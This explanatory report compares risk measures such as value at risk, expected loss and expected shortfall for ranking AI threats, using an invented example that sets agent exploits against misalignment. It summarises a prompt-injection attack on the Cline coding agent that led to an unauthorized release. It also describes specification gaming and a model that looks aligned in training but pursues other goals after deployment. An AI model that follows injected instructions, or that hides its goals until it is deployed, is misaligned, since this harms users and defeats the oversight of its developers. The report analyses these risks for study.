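# Choosing a risk measure for ranking AI threats across time horizons

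## What a risk measure does when threats are ranked

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of possible losses into a single number. Banks use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against bad years, and insurers use similar ones to set premiums. An analyst can also rank threats from artificial intelligence (AI) by giving each threat a distribution of losses, applying the measure to each distribution, and sorting the threats by the results. A government or company that decides which AI threats to deal with first is doing some version of this, even if nobody writes the measure down.

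The choice of measure matters most when the threats differ in kind. Attackers already exploit AI agents (AI systems that act with little supervision), and most of these attacks do limited damage. An AI system that pursued goals its makers never intended might do damage on the scale of whole economies, but nobody has seen that happen. Two measures can rank these threats in opposite orders using the same figures.

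### Where risk measures come from

The theory grew out of a practical problem in finance. A regulator who tells a bank to keep a reserve needs one figure in dollars, but the bank's trading positions have a range of possible results. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, a talk from the late 1990s, Heath described value at risk as the principal tool then in use. This figure is the loss that a position will not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Heath criticized it because it can discourage diversification and does not let a firm divide an overall risk limit among its activities.

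Heath and three co-authors asked what properties a good measure ought to have. Their paper, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), proposed four and reserved the word "coherent" for measures that have all of them. They then used the list to check existing methods, including SPAN, a system that futures exchanges use to set deposits, and the rules of American securities regulators. Insurers had long faced a similar problem, since a premium is also one number that has to represent a distribution of claims.

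Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit the 1999 paper with starting the theory and note its strong connections with the theory of preferences under risk and uncertainty. Those connections make it useful here, because ranking threats means stating a preference among distributions of losses, and a risk measure is one way to express that preference.

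### Loss, and what counts as none

*Loss* here means the harm a threat causes over a stated period. It is a random quantity, and larger values are worse. "The loss from exploits" is undefined without a period, such as a week or five years.

If L is the loss, the *probability of exceedance* at a level x is P(L > x), the chance that the loss is greater than x. A *quantile* is the smallest level that the loss stays at or below with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. The *tail* consists of the losses beyond a high quantile, such as the worst 1% of cases.

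If one threat is more likely than another to exceed any given level of loss, it is worse on any reasonable view, and the probabilities are enough to rank the two. But if their exceedance curves cross, so that one threat is more likely to pass $10 billion and the other is more likely to pass $1,000 billion, the probabilities alone don't settle the order. Someone has to decide how much a loss should count for its size and how much to discount it for being rare, and a risk measure expresses that decision as a formula.

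Loss also needs a zero point. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares outcomes with a *baseline value*, the value that the world would attain if nobody deployed the AI agent. Performance below the baseline is detrimental, and performance above it is beneficial. By this standard, an AI system that does a lot of good has not caused a loss, even if it falls far short of the best possible performance.

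This baseline includes future human progress as well as the present state of the world. Marklund and colleagues give a toy example where the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, with one spot the designer likes and another the designer dislikes. The baseline value is about 7.8. Roughly 4.1 of that reflects the good position past human effort has already reached, and the other 3.7 reflects the improvement people would go on making without the agent. An AI system that destroyed nothing but stopped all further progress would therefore still cause a large loss.

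A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, so the definition needs a scale as well as a zero. For this Marklund and colleagues add *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events with no connection to human preferences. Write B for baseline value and O for orthogonal value. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ B − η(B − O),

that is, if it has fallen at least the fraction η of the way from baseline to orthogonal value. In the grid O is 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half.

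Only the zero point of this definition carries over to a comparison of risk measures, because the definition measures performance as an expected value. An expected value already averages over everything the designer is unsure about, and risk measures differ in how they treat the spread of outcomes before averaging. A world without AI agents would lack the attacks on them but also the useful work they do, so a strict comparison with that baseline would offset the damage with the value of that work. The figures below count only harm, meaning the losses and repair costs from a threat that a world without the AI system would have avoided.

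### The two threats

The term *exploit threat* covers attacks on or through AI agents. One well-documented case involves Cline, a coding agent with around 90,000 weekly downloads. Its developers used Anthropic's AI model Claude to sort the reports that the public files on the code-hosting site GitHub. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, describes the reported attack in *Incident 1680*. An unknown actor used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model has to read. This and a weakness in the project's automated build process gave the attacker credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. On February 17, 2026, someone used a still-valid credential to publish an unauthorized release.

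That release contained an extra command that installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. It went out at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, according to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws. The security firm StepSecurity detected it about 15 minutes later. The release still stayed up for about eight hours and reached roughly 4,000 systems, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Cline said that OpenClaw was not malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data. The harm was small mostly because of what the attacker chose to install.

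Attackers use AI agents as tools too. On November 24, 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its first confirmed cases in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026), which said that every attack known to the agency had compromised the victim's systems. In an interview two days later, the agency's director counted five attacks, four of them successful. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that three of the attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure and that two of those breached their targets, with no major disruptions. Neither the notice nor the interview explains why the count changed.

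A threat of this type consists of many events, each usually contained, whose total over several years is almost certainly above zero. The size of that total is harder to estimate. The Swiss agency found that the number of AI attack tools freely accessible online had nearly doubled since October, but this figure doesn't measure how many attacks occurred, let alone how much money they cost.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment by where the harm starts. In misuse, a person sets out to cause harm, and the AI system may work exactly as designed. In misalignment, the people mean well, but the system pursues goals that differ from what they intended.

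Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train a system on an objective that captures part of it. The system finds ways to score well on the objective while violating the developers' intention, a failure known as specification gaming. In a weak system this is a nuisance. A much more capable system might appear aligned throughout training and reveal different priorities only after deployment, when it has enough power to act on them. It could then cause a catastrophe by rearranging its surroundings to suit its objective, at the expense of whatever the objective left out.

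None of this requires malice. Marklund and colleagues give the analogy of people who cut down a rainforest without wishing to hurt the animals, which suffer anyway. To show why the result could be so bad, they use the building game Minecraft, in which a player may spend a very long time constructing a city. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of blocks contain a city, a park or anything else the player wants, so an arrangement unrelated to the player's wishes will almost certainly lack the city.

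This argument concerns how bad such an outcome would be and gives little indication of how likely a misaligned system is to cause it. An earlier version of the definition did depend on what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, but Marklund and colleagues abandoned it because it relied on facts about the environment that are not obvious. The probability has to be estimated some other way, and past experience is not much help. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for risks that affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Nobody gets to learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so nobody can build up a record of cases from which to estimate their frequency.

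The two threats partly overlap. Grey and Segerie note that misuse can enable misalignment by corrupting a system's training, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. An exploit could also be the first step in a much larger incident. The Hacker News reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency has seen recent AI-assisted attacks that gave intruders a foothold for further agent-driven activity. The Cline attacker put an additional agent on thousands of machines whose owners had not asked for it.

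If an exploit leads to an AI system pursuing unintended goals with catastrophic results, this report counts the loss only under misalignment, to avoid counting it twice. This makes the exploit threat look more self-contained than it is.

### The running example, and value at risk

In an invented example covering five years, the exploit threat has a 90% chance of causing a $20 billion loss and a 10% chance of causing a $60 billion loss. The misalignment threat has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss and otherwise causes none.

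These figures are illustrative. Nobody estimated them from data, and they are convenient more than realistic. Real losses from exploits would not come in two sizes. Some researchers would put the probability of catastrophic misalignment far above one in a thousand. And $10,000 billion, which is less than a tenth of one year's world output, is a low price for the kind of event that Grey and Segerie describe. What the figures do offer is a clear case in which the probabilities of exceedance point both ways:

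| Level of loss | Chance that the exploit loss exceeds it | Chance that the misalignment loss exceeds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 100% | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 10% | 0.1% |
| $60 billion | 0% | 0.1% |
| $10,000 billion | 0% | 0% |

The exploit threat is more likely than the misalignment threat to cause a loss above any given level below $60 billion. For levels from $60 billion to just under $10,000 billion, only the misalignment threat can cause a larger loss. Neither threat is worse at every level, so their ranking depends on the risk measure.

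Value at risk is the simplest measure to try. At the 99% level it is the 99% quantile, the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least 0.99. For the exploit threat, the chance that the loss stays at or below $20 billion is 90%, which is too low, and the chance that it stays at or below $60 billion is 100%, so value at risk is $60 billion. For the misalignment threat, the chance of no loss is 99.9%, which is above 99%, so value at risk is zero.

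Value at risk ranks exploits first and misalignment last, tied with a threat that cannot happen. Misalignment's value at risk would still be zero if the catastrophe were a hundred times larger, or if it were nine times as likely, at 0.9%. Once the probability passes 1%, the figure jumps to the full $10,000 billion.

The ranking depends on the confidence level. At any level up to and including 99.9%, misalignment scores zero. At 99.95%, it scores $10,000 billion against $60 billion for exploits, and the ranking reverses. Ignoring losses beyond the chosen level may be reasonable for a trading desk that wants to know how bad an ordinary bad day can get. It is much harder to defend for a list of AI threats, because the rare outcome is the only reason misalignment is on the list.

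### The four coherence axioms

The axioms of Artzner and colleagues apply to any risk measure. Let X and Y be the losses from two threats over the same period, and let ρ be the measure. Much of the finance literature uses gains instead, which flips some of the signs. The axioms for losses are as follows.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every possible outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A threat that never does more harm than another cannot get a higher number. |
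| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any fixed amount c | A certain extra loss of $5 billion raises the number by exactly $5 billion. |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ > 0 | Doubling every possible loss doubles the number. |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two threats together never get a higher number than the sum of their separate numbers. |

Value at risk satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity, but it can fail subadditivity. For example, two independent threats might each have a 0.6% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. Each causes no loss with probability 99.4%, so each has a value at risk of zero at the 99% level. The chance that at least one causes a loss is about 1.2%, which is more than 1%, so the two together have a value at risk of $100 billion, which is greater than the sum of their separate values at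 risk.

Both faults that Heath named follow from this. A bank that limits each trading desk's value at risk separately may find that every desk is within its limit while the bank as a whole is far over. An investor who splits money between two independent bonds can have a higher value at risk than one who puts it all into a single bond. Someone listing AI threats faces a version of the same problem, because if they divide one danger into enough small categories, each category can score zero.

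### Order and size

A bank's capital rule uses the number itself. If the measure gives $60 billion, the bank holds $60 billion, and if it gave $30 billion, the bank would hold half as much. A regulator would therefore want translation invariance, which means that one more dollar of certain loss raises the required capital by one dollar.

A ranking depends only on the order of the numbers, so squaring a risk measure leaves every threat in its place as long as none of the numbers is negative. The values at risk of 60 and 0 (in billions of dollars) become 3,600 and 0, and exploits still come first. But the squared measure violates translation invariance. A guaranteed extra loss of $5 billion should raise the exploit threat's number by 5, but it raises it by 625, from 3,600 to 4,225. The squared measure also violates positive homogeneity, since doubling every loss quadruples the number. The square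 of a coherent measure is thus not coherent in general, although it produces the same ranking, so it is an open question how far axioms designed for setting reserves should apply to a ranking of threats.

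## The case for ranking by expected loss

Expected loss is the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. If a loss L can take the values x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

E[L] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Anyone who multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity is using expected loss. The expected loss is $24 billion over five years for the exploit threat (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) and $10 billion for the misalignment threat (0.001 × 10,000).

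Exploits rank first by expected loss, as they did by value at risk at the 99% level. But misalignment no longer scores zero, and its score now changes with any change in its probability or loss. If the catastrophe were nine times as likely, at 0.9%, its expected loss would be $90 billion and it would rank first. Misalignment overtakes exploits when its probability exceeds 0.24% or, if the probability stays at 0.1%, when its loss exceeds $24,000 billion.

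### Adding threats together

The expected loss from two threats together is the sum of their separate expected losses, E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y], whether or not the threats are related. Exploits and misalignment together therefore have an expected loss of $34 billion. Because of this additivity, expected loss satisfies subadditivity with equality. It also satisfies the other three axioms, so it is a coherent risk measure.

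Ranking by expected loss solves part of the problem of categories. The pieces of the exploit threat sum to $24 billion however an analyst divides it, whereas under value at risk, a fine enough division could reduce the measured risk to zero. The ranking still depends on the division, though. If the analyst splits the same exploit threat into three of $8 billion each, misalignment moves to the top with $10 billion.

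Additivity also lets an organisation set a total limit on risk and divide it. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors an AI system while people use it. They define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, and they give the AI system's datasets, hardware and models each a maximum allowable risk. The three maximums sum to the total limit. The division is approximate, and they don't claim that the three sources are independent. A harm might need both a bad dataset and a bad model, and someone then has to decide how much of it to attribute to each.

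### Long-run averages, and losses that happen once

Another argument for expected loss is that it predicts the average outcome. An insurer that sells many independent policies will pay out close to the expected claim per policy, so it can base its premiums on that figure and ignore how much individual claims vary.

This works well for exploits. The loss in a single five-year period has a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of $12 billion. The average loss over a hundred independent periods with the same exploit threat has a standard deviation of only $1.2 billion, so it will almost certainly be close to $24 billion.

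For misalignment, the same hundred periods would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, for an average loss of zero. One catastrophe would make the average $100 billion and two would make it $200 billion, so it could never be close to $10 billion. Getting an average as stable as the one for exploits would take about 69,000 periods, or roughly 350,000 years. If the catastrophe were extinction, there would be no further periods to average over.

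A defender of expected loss can reply that the average doesn't have to run over repeats of one threat. Governments make thousands of decisions about unrelated risks, and a government that minimizes expected loss in each will probably do well overall. That is true as long as no single risk can dominate the total, but a $10,000 billion catastrophe would if the other threats cost tens of billions. The objection therefore succeeds against the argument from long-run averages, which gives little reason to score misalignment at $10 billion. The score could still be right, but it needs support from an argument that applies to a single choice.

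### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published such an argument in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns someone who ranks *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and whose ranking obeys four axioms. Applied to threats, the axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two threats, one is worse or they are equally bad.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as bad as B and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C.
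- Continuity: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as bad as B.
- Independence: if A is worse than B, then a gamble between A and some third threat is worse than a gamble with the same odds between B and that third threat.

If a ranking obeys all four conditions, there is a function d, giving the badness of each outcome, such that the ranking always follows the expected value of d. The theorem applies even to a choice made only once.

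The independence condition rules out the most risk measures. It implies that halving the probability of two threats should not change their order, but value at risk can violate this. Suppose threat A has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion loss and threat B is certain to cause a $50 billion loss. At the 99% level, A ranks higher, with a value at risk of $100 billion against B's $50 billion. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each threat materializes at all. A's chance of causing a loss falls to 1%, so its value at risk drops to zero, while B's stays at $50 billion and B now ranks higher. Expected loss ranks B higher in both cases.

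*Absolutist AI* (2023), which considers training AI systems to obey absolute constraints, describes the usual defence of the axioms, a set of "value-pump" arguments. Each is meant to show that someone who violates an axiom will follow a policy certain to leave them worse off by their own standards. For instance, someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might pay a small fee for each of three swaps and end up with what they started with. But as *Absolutist AI* points out, a person who refuses to violate a duty in exchange for more value is not worse off by their own standards. Someone who thinks that no number of prevented hacks could justify any added risk of extinction rejects the continuity axiom, and a value-pump argument may not persuade them.

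Someone who accepts all four axioms has agreed only to rank by the expected value of d, which is expected utility with the sign reversed. This matches ranking by expected loss only if d is linear, meaning that a loss twice as large is always twice as bad. The theorem gives no reason to think d is linear. Losing $10 trillion at once could easily be more than a thousand times as bad as losing $10 billion, because people who have already lost most of what they own suffer more from losing the rest.

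The ranking in the example reverses if badness grows even slightly faster than the loss. If a loss of x has badness xᵃ, misalignment ranks above exploits once a passes about 1.15. When a is 2, exploits have an expected badness of 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 3,600 = 720, and misalignment has 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000. Each loss must be squared before averaging, because squaring the expected losses would not change the ranking.

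Squaring the loss has a precedent in safety regulation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the annual probability of an accident with ten deaths to one in 100,000, and of one with a hundred deaths to one in 10 million. The limit falls by a factor of a hundred when deaths rise tenfold, whereas a limit based on expected deaths would fall by a factor of ten.

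The theorem therefore supports expected loss only if analysts measure loss in units that are equally bad. Counting deaths might meet that condition for someone who thinks every death matters equally. Dollars probably don't meet it for the largest losses.

### Expected harm in AI risk management

Koessler and colleagues applied this way of thinking to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Companies had begun to set *capability thresholds*, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do certain dangerous things. Koessler and colleagues argued that these should be based on *risk thresholds*, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. If a company measures cyber and biological risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, it can spend its safety budget consistently across the two.

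The paper lists an expected value as one possible form for a threshold and notes that regulators more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for deaths. It also recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. Later work sometimes describes the paper as more committed to expected harm than it is.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do make expected harm the basic quantity for misuse. They wanted a minimum standard that could apply to every frontier company. For each type of attack, their formula is

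expected harm per year = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They compare harm with and without AI, then add up the differences across types of attack. The calculation for cyberattacks concerns a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, available to anyone through a public interface. Three of its ten rows show how the formula works:

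| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing for login details | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware or network takeover at large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Strategic attack on a whole country | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2.4 million |

The ten rows add up to $67.9 billion a year, of which $49.65 billion comes from common, low-skill attacks. Taken at face value, these figures would raise the exploit threat's five-year total of $24 billion more than tenfold. But Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs to illustrate the method, and they fitted the baseline to an outside estimate of global cybercrime losses. They also set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero.

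Such a product can change greatly when one factor is estimated differently, as the 60% in the second row shows. That figure comes from a test in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied the chances of success that Barrett and colleagues published in 2025 for each phase of a ransomware attack, and got 8.4%. Using that figure would reduce the product in the second row from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues report the sevenfold gap as an open question.

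The $67.9 billion total also measures something different from the legal standard it is compared with. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage. The total is a yearly sum, mostly of small crimes far below that threshold. Expected loss cannot distinguish a million thefts of $10,000 from one disaster costing $10 billion, and the main dispute between supporters of expected loss and supporters of rival measures is whether a risk measure should.

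For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues used the same formula, measuring harm in casualties, but could not produce a figure. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that N is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these values, but there is no record of outcomes to check the estimates against. Anterola and colleagues also could not find a test that covers a whole attack, that outsiders have validated, and on which current models don't already get top scores.

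Automated AI research, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, didn't fit the formula. It has no precedent and no single route to harm, though it could make both misuse and loss of control more likely. Anterola and colleagues therefore proposed a threshold based on speed, which a model crosses if AI progress runs at five or more times the earlier trend for at least three months. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, they found progress at about 2.7 times the trend.

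An expert group divided threats in a similar way a year earlier. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommended sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm. They thought the method would suit cybersecurity, where organisations already report incidents and small harms tend to come before large ones, but they judged the severity of losing control of an AI system hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. This difficulty creates a practical rather than a mathematical bias, because a threat with no credible figure tends to be left out of a table of figures. Misalignment could therefore end up unranked instead of second.

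### The price of extinction

In the running example, the misalignment catastrophe costs $10,000 billion, or $1,250 for each of the world's roughly 8 billion people. The two threats would have equal expected losses if the catastrophe cost $24,000 billion, or $3,000 per person. Both figures are far too low if the catastrophe would kill everyone, since American regulators value preventing one death at millions of dollars. Even at $1 million per person, extinction would cost $8 million billion, and a 0.1% chance of it would have an expected loss of $8,000 billion, over 300 times that of exploits.

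That calculation counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and some philosophers think that loss is most of what makes extinction bad. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, quotes a 2013 calculation by Nick Bostrom, who estimated that civilization descended from Earth might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom wrote that even if that estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. The quoted figures multiply to 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times as many.

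On Bostrom's figures, a 0.1% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 10⁴⁷ lives. If only one misalignment catastrophe in a million led to extinction, the expected loss would still be 10⁴¹ lives. Misalignment ranks first, and no plausible correction to the other figures would change that unless the analyst discounts future lives heavily.

Expected loss can rank misalignment first or last at the same probability, depending on how large a loss extinction is assumed to be. Anyone who ranks these threats by expected loss has to choose that value, and readers can't interpret the ranking without knowing it. If future lives are counted, the threats are ranked by their probability of causing extinction, and whether exploits cost $20 billion or $60 billion doesn't affect the order.

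### Fanaticism

Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for the view that a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability. On this view, a threat with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance could top the list. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) asks whether people should make significant sacrifices to reduce the chance of an extremely bad outcome very slightly.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), illustrates the problem with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first will certainly save one person from malaria. The second studies how to run minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and has a chance of perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ of making infinitely many happy lives possible. The second charity has the higher expected value. This would still be true if the first could save a billion people, or if the number of future lives were finite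 but large enough.

Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson shares the intuition but doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study that Wilkinson cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Wilkinson's main argument is that every way of avoiding fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it.

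*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to avoid preferring tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by 0.1% of its current value. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 of them, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

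The paradox also applies to losses. A threat with a 99.9% chance of causing a $200 billion loss seems worse than one that is certain to cause a $20 billion loss, and a threat with a 99.8% chance of causing a $2,000 billion loss seems worse still. If every further step like this makes things worse and the ranking is transitive, a threat that will almost certainly never happen eventually ranks above the guaranteed $20 billion loss. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a theory has only three options. It can accept this result, which they call recklessness. It can be timid, which for losses means that at some point no increase in the loss, however large, outweighs a tiny fall in its probability. Or it can give up transitivity, in which case it may not produce a ranking.

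For someone who ranks by expected value, timidity amounts to putting a limit on how bad things can get. With a limit of $10,000 billion, for example, any threat with a probability below 0.24% would rank behind exploits, however terrible. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has such a limit, since each additional year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less than the one before. They and Wilkinson also stress a strange consequence of limiting total badness. If past suffering has already brought the total close to the limit, another disaster adds little, so the ranking of present threats could depend on how much people suffered in ancient Egypt.

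A physical limit on losses, set by how many people can die, keeps remote threats low in the ranking only if the limit is low enough, though it may seem more natural than a moral limit. If only the present population counts, a 1 in 10²¹ chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to far less than one expected death. But 10⁵² lives is also a finite limit, and under it a threat with a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰ has an expected loss of a trillion lives.

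Some philosophers have looked for an alternative to expected value that keeps its appeal in ordinary cases. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposed relying on *stochastic dominance*, which ranks one threat above another if it is at least as likely to exceed every level of loss and more likely to exceed some. This rule does not rank exploits against misalignment when the two are considered alone, because their exceedance curves cross. Tarsney later argued in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be maintained in full generality.

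*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) keeps standard decision theory and questions the inputs instead. It addresses Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. Its reply, "many muggers", is modelled on the old objection to Pascal's wager that other gods might reward the opposite choice. A similar reply could justify dismissing many far-fetched threats, since each may be offset by an equally far-fetched possibility in the opposite direction. It is less useful against misalignment, because the argument that a capable system might pursue the wrong goals has no obvious counterpart of this kind.

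The probability of the misalignment threat is not tiny in the sense these philosophers mean. A 0.1% chance over five years is about 2 in 10,000 per year. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours. Regulators routinely act on probabilities this small, and few people consider that fanatical. The objection has more force against someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10²⁰ and still ranks it first because of all the future lives that might be lost.

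## The case for ranking by expected shortfall

Misalignment ranks second by expected loss because a 0.1% chance of catastrophe counts as 0.1% of the catastrophe's size. An official whose job is to prevent disasters might care more about bad five-year periods than about the average one. *Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 2.5%.

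Value at risk depends on the same bad cases as expected shortfall but gives only the smallest loss among them. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) call this a strange thing to ask for and consider it more natural to ask for the average loss in those cases.

Suppose an analyst simulates 1,000 five-year periods and, for each threat, averages the 25 largest losses. Exploits cause a $60 billion loss in about 100 of the periods, so their average is $60 billion. A misalignment catastrophe occurs in about one period and causes a $10,000 billion loss. The other 24 losses in its average are zero, so the average is $400 billion and misalignment now ranks first.

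In symbols, if VaRᵤ(L) is the value at risk at level u, the expected shortfall at level p is

ESₚ(L) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaRᵤ(L) du, with u running from p to 1.

Expected shortfall at level p is the average of all the quantiles above p. When p is 97.5%, these quantiles are all $60 billion for exploits. For misalignment, they are zero up to 99.9% and $10,000 billion beyond it. The catastrophe therefore fills 0.1 of the 2.5 percentage points, or 4% of the tail, which gives misalignment an expected shortfall of $400 billion. At this level, misalignment ranks first if its probability is above 0.015%, compared with 0.24% under expected loss.

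### The 30% crossover

If the "worst share" is 100% of cases, expected shortfall equals expected loss and exploits rank first. The order must therefore change at some share between 100% and 2.5%.

Let s be the share of worst cases being averaged. When s is at least 10%, it includes all the cases where exploits cost $60 billion, and the rest of the share consists of cases where they cost $20 billion. In billions of dollars, the average is

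(0.1 × 60 + (s − 0.1) × 20) / s = (4 + 20s) / s.

Misalignment ranks first whenever expected shortfall averages over less than the worst 30% of cases. If s is the share of cases averaged, the average loss from misalignment is 10/s billion dollars as long as s is at least 0.1%. This equals the average loss from exploits when 4 + 20s = 10, which gives s = 0.3. When s is below 10%, the average for exploits stays at $60 billion, while the average for misalignment is more than $100 billion.

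| Share of worst cases averaged | Exploits | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $24 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $28 billion | $20 billion |
| 30% | $33.3 billion | $33.3 billion |
| 10% | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| 2.5% | $60 billion | $400 billion |
| 1% | $60 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 0.1% | $60 billion | $10,000 billion |

### Reserves and lumps

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a second formula for expected shortfall. It is the smallest value that

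m + E[max(L − m, 0)] / (1 − p)

can take when m is free to vary. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, describe m as cash paid in advance. At the 97.5% level, 1/(1 − p) is 40, so the formula describes someone who sets aside m now and pays a penalty of $40 for every dollar of loss that m doesn't cover. Expected shortfall is the lowest expected total cost they can achieve.

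Each dollar added to the reserve saves $40 times the chance that the loss exceeds the reserve. For exploits, an extra dollar saves $4 while the reserve is between $20 billion and $60 billion, and nothing above that. The best reserve is therefore $60 billion, which is also the total cost. For misalignment, an extra dollar saves only four cents, so the best reserve is zero and the whole cost is the penalty, 40 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 400. In both cases the best reserve equals the value at risk. Expected shortfall also includes the penalty for losses above the reserve, which is the entire cost for misalignment.

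A simpler definition of expected shortfall averages all losses at or above the value at risk. This works for smooth distributions, but the misalignment distribution has 99.9% of its probability at zero, so its value at risk at 97.5% is also zero. Because no loss is below zero, the simpler definition averages over every outcome. The result is $10 billion, which would move misalignment back to second place.

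Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, avoid this by counting only as much of the lump as it takes to fill the tail. If v is the value at risk, their definition, rewritten for losses, is

ESₚ(L) = (A + v × (1 − p − P(L > v))) / (1 − p),

where A is the part of the expected loss that comes from losses above v. For misalignment this gives (10 + 0 × 0.024) / 0.025 = 400, as it should.

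The simple definition can also violate subadditivity, as Acerbi and Tasche show with two bonds that never default together. Suppose two threats each have a 1.5% chance of causing a $100 billion loss and never strike in the same period. The simple definition assigns $1.5 billion to each threat but $100 billion to the pair, so an analyst could hide most of the danger by listing the two separately. Expected shortfall assigns $60 billion to each and $100 billion to the pair.

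Expected shortfall satisfies all four coherence axioms, including subadditivity: the expected shortfall of two threats combined cannot exceed the sum of their separate expected shortfalls. In the simulation, this holds because neither threat can have a higher average loss over the worst 25 periods for the pair than over its own worst 25.

### Why bank regulators adopted it

The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, proposed in 2012 to replace value at risk with expected shortfall for trading losses. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) says the main reason was that value at risk cannot capture tail risk. The financial crisis had shown that banks held too little capital against their trading positions.

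The Committee also lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%. It judged that the new measure would capture a broadly similar amount of risk, give more stable results, and often be less sensitive to extreme observations. For a normal distribution, 99% value at risk and 97.5% expected shortfall are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, but for misalignment they are zero and $400 billion.

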